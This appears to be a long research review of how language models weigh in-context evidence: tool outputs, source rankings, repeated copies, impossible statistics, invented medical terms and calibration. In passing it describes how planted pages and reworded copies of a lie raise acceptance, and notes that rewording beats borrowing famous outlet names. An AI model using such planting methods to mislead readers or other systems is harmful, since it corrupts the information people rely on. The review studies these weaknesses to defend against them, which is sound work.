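All nine models gave less weight to their own prior when the proposed answer came as a tool's output than when a user stated it. One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, discarded its prior completely in the tool case. Users could get some of the same effect by mentioning a tool. Every model accepted the answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed 137" than "I believe the answer is 137", though the models had no way to tell whether any calculator existed.

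The prior had a low weight but still affected which errors a model accepted. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials and comparable wrong answers in 6%. A model can therefore resist a false report without a second text if it already assigns the proposed answer a low probability.

### Adopting answers the model has rejected

A model might also defend itself by checking the proposed answer directly. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles, in which a solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, since one broken condition is enough to reject a proposed solution. They showed each of twelve models proposed settings that broke at least one condition, and every model adopted them between 93% and 100% of the time.

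The models could recognise most of these settings as wrong. In separate trials, the experimenters asked them to judge the same settings and let them show their working. Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the settings, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Whether a model rejected a setting when judging it made almost no difference to whether it adopted that setting when solving the puzzle. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty setting in the first task and adopted every one in the second.

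The gap was smaller in some scientific tasks but often still large. In the 18 model-task combinations where the checking results were informative enough to use, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. The main exception was a task about reversing strands of DNA, where the model could check an answer letter by letter and a correct rejection measurably lowered adoption.

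How long a model reasons before answering also seems to matter. Ten of the twelve models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (roughly, word fragments) available for reasoning. Gemma-4-31B used more. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, but when it could reason first, the rate fell from 45% to 21% as its reasoning got longer. All twelve models have downloadable weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems, which commonly reason at length before they answer.

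### What follows when the model has almost no prior

Kawada and Kellis studied questions on which models had some idea of the answer. They did not test the law on questions like where Edvin Tarrow trained, so what it implies for such questions is an inference.

Suppose a model regards 50 towns as equally likely places for Tarrow's apprenticeship. The prior odds between any two of them are then 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The prior weight no longer matters, and the push alone decides the result. If a page proposes Leipzig, the law gives:

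p(Leipzig) = e^φ / (e^φ + 49)

With a push of 7, the smallest in the measured range, the model becomes 96% confident in Leipzig. It would become just as confident in Utrecht, the true answer, if a page of the same kind gave that answer instead, because the formula is the same for both.

A rational reader would also move towards Leipzig, but by an amount that depends on the source. Suppose pages of this kind are right with probability r and their errors fall evenly on the other 49 towns. The probability that a page gives Leipzig as the answer is then r if Leipzig is right and (1 − r)/49 if some other town is. The page should multiply the reader's odds by 49r/(1 − r), which leaves the reader with a confidence of r. For pages that are right 70% of the time, the correct push is about 4.7 in log-odds. A push of 7 would suit only pages that are right about 96% of the time.

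If the inference holds, the model loses two defences that worked on familiar questions, because it has neither a low prior for the false answer nor anything to check that answer against. Its accuracy then depends on whether less reliable pages influence it less. Kawada and Kellis found that cues about the source do change a page's influence, but those cues were statements in the text about its own origin, which anyone can write.

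The inference has weak points. A sentence about an organ builder may influence a model less than a calculator's output does. A model may also start with most of its probability on "I don't know", whereas the law comes from tasks that all had definite answers. The 1.5% ratio that Longpre and colleagues found for unfamiliar answers is consistent with the inference, but reports about invented people test it more directly.

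### Which source wins, and what repetition does

Sometimes a model has no prior and is given two texts that disagree. To study this case, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, created 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, events and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded how likely each of 13 models with downloadable weights was to choose each version, then attached a source to each table and measured how far the probabilities moved.

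Every model favoured a version with a named source over one without. Models generally ranked government bodies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage. Some preferences were slight, and the smallest Gemma model favoured a government body over a social media user by only 3.4 percentage points.

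So models do respond to who is making a claim, even when the content gives them no reason to choose. This counts against a strong version of the thesis, that only disagreement affects what they believe. But a model could rank sources and still completely trust any source that appears alone. For example, it could believe every anonymous post it reads and still side with the civil registry when a post contradicts it.

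Repetition overturned the models' ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government body against two identical tables from the same social media user, all 13 models favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points in their probabilities. The shift was 34 points when the two tables came from different users. When the researchers put both users' names above a single copy of the table, the shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models were therefore responding mainly to the number of copies, although the number of people vouching for the claim should have mattered more. Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

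Kawada and Kellis found nearly the opposite. When they repeated an identical message, their models largely discounted the second copy. Their messages proposed answers to sums, which the models could partly work out, and no other text disagreed. Schuster and colleagues used tables about invented things and always included a rival table. Neither experiment shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results. The tables are the better guide for obscure topics, since a model's memory can't help with obscure topics or invented things.

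Schuster and colleagues also included an option for saying that the question could not be answered, which was the sensible choice when two unsourced tables disagreed. Nine of the 13 models gave this option a probability of 20% or less, and seven of those gave it under 3%. The other four, all with at least 14 billion parameters, gave it between 30% and 59%. Most of the models therefore picked a side even when they had direct evidence that one of the tables was wrong and no way to tell which. The experiment did not let the models reason step by step, and doing so might have changed this result.

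### Statistics that cannot be right

A model that faces disagreement could look for flaws in what each source says. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley tested whether models do this, using six systems: three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a number, and then gave its own estimate. The number was a customer retention rate, a return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. One source, the focal source, gave a figure that differed from some or all of the others. Pradhan and Goley varied how that source backed up its figure and measured its influence as follows:

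influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (focal figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means that it followed the focal source.

In some threads the source's statistics were impossible. In one, an analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at around 82%. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to allow for chance in the sample) of 48.97% to 49.03%, but with the study's sample of 2,400 it should be about 4 percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously tight, but decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway and settled on 52 to 55%, an influence of between 0.82 and 0.91.

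Across the study, a bare figure or one backed by jargon from the wrong field had little influence on the models. When one source disagreed with all the others, a plausible description of a method moved the models most of the way to that source's figure. Adding valid statistics increased the source's influence further. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase, though a careful reader would have given them no credit.

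The models could find some of these flaws when Pradhan and Goley asked them to review the focal source's claim by itself. They counted a flaw as found only when a model named the specific error. All six models identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified an impossible p-value in the advertising scenario more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim under this prompt, so criticism alone did not indicate a flaw.

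In the threads, the models rarely used this ability. The five whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible confidence interval in 12% to 29% of cases, and the other two kinds of statistic in 6% or fewer. Even when they questioned a statistic, they usually endorsed the source. The 74% figure comes from threads in which the other three sources all disagreed with the focal source, so the models credited impossible numbers even when the disagreement was open.

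Pradhan and Goley then tried three instructions. Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent, or giving them a checklist of the exact errors to look for, made several models trust the impossible statistics less. Those models also trusted valid statistics less, so Pradhan and Goley concluded that prompting produces blanket scepticism. This describes Sonnet well, since its score fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones when it was told to verify.

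The conclusion is too sweeping for two of the models, which could partly tell impossible statistics from valid ones when given the checklist. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. But the checklist requires someone to know in advance what is wrong, and it made Qwen and OLMo trust both kinds of statistics more.

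### Disagreement in real search results

Sources disagree for many reasons, and doubt is the right response to only some of them. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gathered 458 questions, each with about nine pages from real search results. Expert annotators sorted the questions into five categories, each with its own standard for a good response. The last column below gives the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses that met the standard, with its reasoning mode on and an ordinary prompt. The researchers scored the last two categories together.

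| Category | Example | Appropriate response | Questions | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer plainly, without expressing doubt | 161 | 78.4% |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 | 83.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 | 36.2% |
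| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent answer | 62 | 74.2% (both) |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 | 74.2% (both) |

The model did worst where sources disagreed and no single answer was correct. It often presented only one side, or presented several but leaned heavily towards one. Yet when it failed on questions with no conflict, it often hedged or offered several possible answers. The doubt in its responses was therefore a poor guide to whether the sources disagreed. When Cattan and colleagues had the model classify the type of conflict before answering, its score on conflicting opinions rose to 73.3%. Much of the problem, then, was that it did not account for the disagreement unless prompted. Even when asked directly, the best model named the right category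 only 65.3% of the time.

Newer models still make one-sided statements. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B documents on 100 controversial questions, broke the responses into single claims, and compared each claim with each document. A claim that acknowledged both sides could count as supported by documents on either side. Even so, 51% to 54% of the claims had at least one document for them and at least one against. Prompts that asked for balance changed that share by at most about two percentage points.

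These results weaken the assumption that disagreement lowers a model's confidence. A contradicting text often changes a model's answer, as the health questions showed, but the model may give the new answer as confidently as the old one. If so, contested claims are a weak point too, although a contradicting text at least gives the model a chance of reaching the correct answer.

### What the designs leave out

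Most of these experiments exclude uncontested claims by design. The memorization ratio requires the model to remember an answer that the new text contradicts. Xie and colleagues discarded every question to which a model replied "Unknown", which for ChatGPT was 11% of the questions about people, films and places. They also discarded questions on which the model's memory was unsteady. This removed the questions most like the one about Tarrow. When questions the model can't answer from memory remain, the ratio can mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a very low score may mean only that the model never knew the original answer.

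Experiments on conflict between texts have a similar gap. Schuster and colleagues always showed at least two incompatible versions. Pradhan and Goley did include threads in which every source agreed, but they left these out when they analysed how presentation and agreement interact, because there was no disagreement for presentation to affect. The conflicts are also mostly artificial. According to *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers built most existing datasets by swapping names or having a language model write the contradictions.

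Cattan and colleagues included 161 questions without conflict, but their scoring would miss a false answer that every page shared. Annotators took the correct answer from the search results, so an error repeated on every page could be recorded as correct, and a model would meet the standard by stating it without doubt. The count of five cases of misinformation has the same limit. They suggest that false information is rare among top search results, which may be true, but their definition of misinformation requires the pages to disagree, so a falsehood that no page disputed would have been classed as "no conflict".

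Most ordinary factual questions also don't bring back contradictory evidence. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 25% of unambiguous questions did. Most of the answers to the other 75% are probably right, because many of those questions concern well-covered subjects, but experiments built around disagreement cannot show how a model treats the wrong answers among them.

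## How models weigh one report and copies of it

An experimenter can test how a model treats an undisputed claim by showing it a single report about something it has never encountered. People often rightly believe a single report, so acceptance alone would not prove the model gullible. To judge the result, the experimenter has to work out how much one report should count.

### What one report is worth

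Suppose a person is equally likely to come from any of 1,000 cities, and a source that is right about birthplaces 80% of the time names Lima. The chance that Lima is correct is 80% only if the source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong cities, as the earlier calculation about Edvin Tarrow assumed.

Suppose the source reports on a million people, 1,000 from each of 1,000 cities. It correctly names Lima for 800 of the 1,000 people from there. It makes 200,000 errors in all, and if these are spread evenly across the cities, about 200 of them name Lima. The source therefore places about 1,000 people in Lima, and 800 of them, or 80%, really come from there.

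Suppose another source is also right 80% of the time, but names Lima whenever it is wrong about someone from another city. It too correctly places 800 people in Lima, but it also places 20% of the 999,000 people from elsewhere there, which is 199,800 people. Only about 0.4% of the 200,600 people it places in Lima come from there. When this source names any other city, it is almost certainly right.

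Bayes' rule gives the same results. The odds on Lima start at 1 to 999, and the report multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is 0.8 divided by the chance of naming Lima wrongly:

errors fall evenly: odds = 1/999 × 0.8 / (0.2/999) = 4, or a probability of 80%

errors always name Lima: odds = 1/999 × 0.8 / 0.2 ≈ 0.004, or a probability of 0.4%

A report's weight therefore depends on how likely its source would be to make this particular claim if it were false. An honest source that makes a mistake could name any of 999 wrong cities, so it would be unlikely to name Lima by chance, but a liar may have chosen Lima in advance. A record of general accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, because a website's owner can be truthful about everything except the one subject they want to lie about.

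A few planted pages can make the claim they repeat unreliable, even when almost all other pages are honest. If 1 page in 100 comes from someone who names Lima whatever the truth is, and the other 99 come from honest sources whose errors fall evenly, then a million pages will include 10,000 planted pages and about 990 honest ones that name Lima. A page that names Lima is right about 7% of the time, while a page that names any other city is right 80% of the time. A reader who has learned that pages are right four times in five will apply that figure to both.

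Honest errors can cluster too. If local historians tend to guess Leipzig when an organ builder's records are missing, a page that gives Leipzig is weaker evidence than a page that gives a village nobody would have guessed.

### Judging claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues tested how models weigh a single report, using claims about invented people so that no model could rely on memory. A typical claim was that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They asked Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion parameters), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as careful fact-checkers. Each model read one-sentence news reports from invented outlets and answered "true" or "false".

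The set included 160 claims about invented people. The researchers decided which 80 would count as true and which 80 as lies. Another 80 claims contradicted known facts, and 80 more changed known facts in ways the researchers treated as genuine updates.

Each claim appeared in nine conditions. The judge was given the claim alone, with one report, or with three, five or ten identical reports from different outlets. In two other conditions, it was given three differently worded reports, or three identical reports mixed with seven about other subjects. The last two conditions added a note to three or ten identical reports, saying that all were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows the share of lies about invented people that each judge accepted in seven of these conditions.

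| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies and note | 10 copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1% of these claims. With one uncontested report, acceptance ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the judge. The law Kawada and Kellis proposed suggested that a model with no prior opinion would become almost certain of whatever it read on a page. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this, but Llama 3.2 did not.

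However, the fact-checking format may have made it easier to express doubt. A fact-checker can answer "false", but an assistant asked where Tarrow trained must either name a town or answer "I don't know", and the only town it has been given is Leipzig. Models probably accept such claims more often in ordinary question answering than they did in this experiment.

The judges accepted truths about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies in every condition. The design almost guaranteed this, because nothing in the reports distinguished the truths from the lies. Equal treatment makes uncontested claims a weak point only if the judges also accept claims often, and how often they did depended on the judge and on how many reports it saw.

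Accepting a single report may also have been reasonable. Newspapers usually get birthplaces right, so a judge that accepted every such report would do well on ordinary news. This approach did badly here because half of the claims about invented people were lies, and the researchers gave the judges no hint of this.

Memory made a large difference. The next table shows what three judges accepted after reading three copies of a report.

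| Judge | Lies about invented people | Lies about known facts | Genuine updates to known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 90% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 31% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 16% | 11% |

The first two columns support the thesis more directly than most experiments do. The judges saw the same amount of evidence for both kinds of lie, but accepted far fewer lies when the reports contradicted their memory. The last column shows that memory protected them only by making them resist change in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted even fewer genuine updates than lies. When the three reports used different words, acceptance rose to 25–51% for lies about known facts and 28–53% for updates.

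Requiring a verdict exaggerated how much some judges believed. When Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the lies backed by one report, down from 64%, and answered "unsure" for the rest. phi4 answered "unsure" for about two thirds, but its acceptance rate rose from 21% to 33%. So both models could treat one report as insufficient. They abstained much less when there were copies. With three copies, phi4 accepted 96% of the lies and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all of them when there were three differently worded reports.

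Older evidence also suggests that a model can adopt answers from a poor source even as its stated confidence falls. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions with texts that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague recollection. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, so it was evidently adopting the texts' answers. Its average stated confidence was 90%, compared with 92.5% with no text and 99% with sound evidence. The answers in these texts happened to be right, but a model that adopts answers this way would adopt wrong ones too.

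### Why copies are not corroboration

A second report is valuable when its author gathered the information separately. Suppose two independent sources of the honest kind both name Lima. Each report multiplies the odds on Lima by 3,996, so they go from 999 to 1 against to about 16,000 to 1 in favor. Agreement is strong evidence because two sources that err separately would hardly ever name the same wrong city.

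A newspaper that reprints the first report will name Lima whether or not the report is correct, so the reprint multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 80%. In practice, a reprint may carry a little information, since an editor might refuse a story that looked doubtful, but an editor who has never heard of Ta Tasken has no basis for doubting this one.

Separate sources don't help much either if their errors all favor the same answer. Two sources that always name Lima when they are wrong would raise its probability only to about 1.6%, even if each went wrong on separate occasions.

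Copying is common in news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the articles' counterparts and the search could not detect reworded copies. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 123 were related, mostly because the outlets had used the same agency story, had the same owner or had bought the same syndicated piece.

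In the judging experiment, Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies much like new evidence. Going from one report to three copies changed 52 of Llama 3.2's 80 verdicts and 55 of phi4's from rejection to acceptance, and none the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate had little room to rise, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be due to chance.

This mistake is partly understandable, because two reporters could easily write the same short sentence about someone's birthplace without copying each other. But the note about reprints stated explicitly that the reports were one source, and adding it did not significantly change the acceptance rate of either Llama 3.2 or phi4.

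Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. Both models also accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, which wouldn't happen if they were simply counting reports. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's ten-copy answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but it accepted only 61% even with those answers excluded.

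Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of where the reports came from, but it overreacted. Three reports known to be reprints should count as one report, and with one report it had accepted 64% of lies. With the note that the reports were reprints, it accepted no lies and also rejected every truth about an invented person. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. A table listing the same wire story as the origin of each report had almost the same effect, even without an instruction. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge.

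Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted every lie that came in three different wordings, and 36% of them when a note explained that the three versions were rewrites of one story. It accepted only 50% when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, perhaps because three rival organisations would not normally publish the same words. At least with this model, someone planting a lie would do better to reword each copy than to borrow famous names.

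The experiment has several limits. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, which the researchers ran in compressed form, and the Gemini 2.5 models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to answer with its smallest allowance for reasoning. Real articles are much longer than the one-sentence reports used here, and real outlets have reputations. With 80 claims in each cell, a percentage could be off by as much as 11 points. The work comes from a team of three, two of them at the same company, so replication by others would be useful. The team also simulated a model that keeps learning from news, and found that showing the judge only one report from each group of copies kept some lies out.

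### Counting partly dependent reports

Many related reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Three journalists who attend the same press conference share whatever errors the speaker makes, but each may also mishear something. Their reports together are worth more than one independent report and less than three. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, a standard formula gives the value of k reports whose errors have correlation ρ:

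equivalent number of independent reports = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.9 independent reports. If the correlation is 1, any number of reports counts as exactly one. Treating dependent reports as independent is called double counting.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how far models double count by giving them problems with an exact answer. Each problem stated a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that a statement was true. Two independent sources each issued three reports on the statement, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation in correctness between reports from the same source from 0 to 1. The prompt disclosed all of this, including which reports shared a source, so a model had enough information to calculate the probability that the statement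 was true.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 problems, respectively. They also correctly gave a paraphrase of a report no more weight than a verbatim copy, but gave some weight to a new report from the same source. These results are the clearest evidence that strong models need not double count.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreement between reports from the same source. The table compares the correct weight of three agreeing reports from one source with the average weight that Shao and colleagues inferred from Haiku's answers. A weight of 1 equals one independent report.

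| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the second and third reports only repeat the first. If a statement starts at 50% and both sources support it with three such reports each, the correct probability is 77.5%, but Haiku's weight implies about 97%. Two open-weight models did even worse on pure repetition. Qwen2.5-32B gave three such reports a weight of 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B gave them 5.5. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error, using the reports too little and staying close to the prior probability.

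Reasoning may matter as much as size here. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off, though Haiku could still show some working. When the researchers told the models to give only the answer, Haiku came within 0.001 of the exact value on 75 of 998 problems, down from 375. The two runs differed in more than the prompt, but the result fits what Kawada and Kellis found about models that have to answer at once.

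The effect of telling a model to count each source once depends on what the model was already doing. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This brought Haiku much closer to the exact answers when the reports were pure repetition. But Opus and Sol followed the instruction faithfully even when the reports were independent, and became less accurate because they discarded good evidence.

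Real reports rarely come with a stated correlation. In a further test, the models saw one of four verbal descriptions of the dependence instead of figures. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435, down from all 998 with the figures. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since the exact answer used numbers that the models could no longer see. Both still gave agreeing reports less weight when the description implied more dependence. So the strongest models can discount dependent reports once they know about the dependence, but a search assistant usually has to discover the dependence itself.

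### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Medical research offers a realistic test, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. Two papers from the same trial have different titles, authors and findings, so they don't look like copies. But they draw on the same patients, so a flaw in how the trial recruited or treated those patients would affect both.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) examined how models handle papers of this kind. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The initial evidence came from a trial called STRIVE, and the two further papers were a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, it read the later STRIVE paper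 and then assessed the evidence for the claim, and in all five attempts it marked that paper as independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in the two other cases of this type in the original set, which concerned an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. When asked, it could tell that the papers shared a trial, but it did not take this into account when weighing the evidence. In two later cases, telling it to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and it still gave proper credit to the independent trial. The study shows that the failure occurs, but it has too few cases to show how common it is. The repeated attempts used the same text, so they mainly show that the model's answers were stable.

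Other models respond to shared origins without such an instruction, at least when the text states them explicitly. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios and measured how much changing one feature at a time shifted a model's choices. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of choices for one answer by 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed it by 5.7. When the second speaker passed on a separate observation instead, the share changed by a further 58.7 points. This further change was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

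These results suggest that models do more than count how many sources make a claim. But the effect of independence was not consistent. In another set of scenarios, where the sources' past accuracy and the quality of their evidence also varied, whether the reports were independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point. Its choices may have followed the sources' past records so closely that independence could make little difference.

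Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising and using information when they looked at those past records. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed; one had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and its choices reversed completely when the researchers swapped the two records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change its choices. A model may therefore identify the source of a lone report as poor and still give the report full weight. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of a swap from 1 to about 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B, so part of the problem was that the model did not use information it already had.

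When documents don't reveal their origin, models may have more trouble. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and showed models only documents that opposed their initial answer. Across four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents.

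The comparison is less one-sided than those rates suggest. The answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Repetition therefore changed more answers overall but took more texts per changed answer. These models are also older than the ones Shao and colleagues found to be almost exact. Still, the result agrees with Schuster and colleagues' finding that two copies of a table outweighed a source that models otherwise preferred.

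### Invented terms in medical questions

A false claim can also reach a model in the user's question, without any report to support it. A doctor might ask how to treat a patient with a high blood level of a substance that doesn't exist. No text contradicts the claim, because nobody has had a reason to write that the substance is imaginary.

Not recognizing the substance should still give a model good reason to question the blood test, because a large body of medical writing in its training data would very probably mention any blood test in regular use. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an unfamiliar name like Ta Tasken, since most real people don't appear in the training data.

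Omar and colleagues tested whether models raise this kind of doubt. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading language models (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*). HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports 300 such queries, with inventions such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Medical Economics (2025) gives the top figure as 83%.

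The models often explained the invented thing confidently and at length, perhaps because the names combine familiar medical parts. A model that has learned what "neuro" and "statin" usually mean can produce a plausible account of neurostatin without having learned anything about it.

The researchers then added a line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. This cut the errors nearly in half, so the models had some ability to doubt the terms but often didn't use it until prompted. A lower error rate on invented terms doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because a model told to be wary might also dismiss real but rare tests, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims along with false ones when given the note about reprints. A fair test of the warning would also include real but rare conditions.

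More recent work on dentistry found that the problem persisted in several widely used models. In May and June 2026, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented type of brace or measurement. The models had no access to search.

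The researchers found a hallucination in 89.8% of the 500 responses, but most of the errors were references they could not verify, so this headline figure is a poor measure of how the models handled invented things. A better measure is the 98 responses that described a non-existent appliance at some length without expressing doubt. Only the 45 questions with an invented element could produce this error. The five models gave 225 responses to those questions, so the error rate was about 44%. Invented treatment protocols, a separate category, made up most of the 65 responses that the researchers judged could alter a patient's treatment.

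The count is approximate because it comes from an automatic rule that searched the responses for hedging phrases. The rule could miss a description of an imaginary brace if it included the word "may", and could count a flat denial as acceptance if it contained none of the listed phrases. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and the models were not the strongest available by mid-2026. Still, the results show that a model can describe a thing as real when it has no memory of it and no text supporting its existence beyond the question.

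## Confidence on topics with little coverage

A model that accepts uncontested falsehoods would do less harm if it sounded unsure on topics where such falsehoods are common. A student who heard "possibly Leipzig, but I know almost nothing about Edvin Tarrow" would know to look further. The usual tests can fail to show whether a model's confidence falls when it has little information, because they average over topics of every kind.

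### How a good average hides a bad subgroup

The strict definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take it from the statistician A. P. Dawid: for every probability t, it should rain on a share t of the days for which the forecaster predicted t. For a model that attaches a confidence to each claim, this becomes:

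P(claim is true | stated confidence is t) = t, for every t

A forecaster can meet this standard without knowing anything about a particular day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, saying "30%" every morning is enough. The standard also doesn't depend on what the claims are about, so a model can meet it while being badly wrong about one kind of claim.

For example, a model might state 90% confidence in each of 1,000 claims, of which 900 concern well-covered topics and 100 concern thinly covered ones:

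| Topics | Claims | True | Errors expected at 90% confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 900 | 846 (94%) | 90 | 54 |
| Thinly covered | 100 | 54 (54%) | 10 | 46 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 | 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set because being 4 points too cautious on the 900 well-covered claims exactly offsets being 36 points too confident on the 100 thinly covered ones. A user who asks only about thinly covered topics meets more than four times as many errors as the model's confidence implies. The gap could be even larger with the same 90% average, if all 900 well-covered claims were true and all 100 others were false.

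The remedy in principle is to require calibration within each group g:

P(claim is true | stated confidence is t, topic is in group g) = t, for every t and g

Testing a model's confidence on these topics requires many questions with known answers, but the shortage of sources that misleads the model also makes the correct answers hard to establish. A test writer who requires two sources for every answer will leave out the claims that have only one.

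### Why models invent facts they never saw

A model that has learned nothing about a question can guess or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained only to predict text will often guess, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear just once in its training data.

The proof uses a statistical method called Good-Turing estimation, which goes back to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next item will be missing from a sample as the share of the sample made up of items that occur once. This works because an item taken out of the sample is missing from the rest only if it occurred once, so the share of one-off items is also the share that would have been new if they had come last. If 20 of 100 birthday notices name a person whom no other notice mentions, about 20% of further notices will concern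 new people.

A model that predicts text well has to allow for those new people, so it gives about 20% of its probability to statements about birthdays it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of these statements are false. The model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know" or by repeating only what it has seen, but training penalizes both because they make its output match real text less well.

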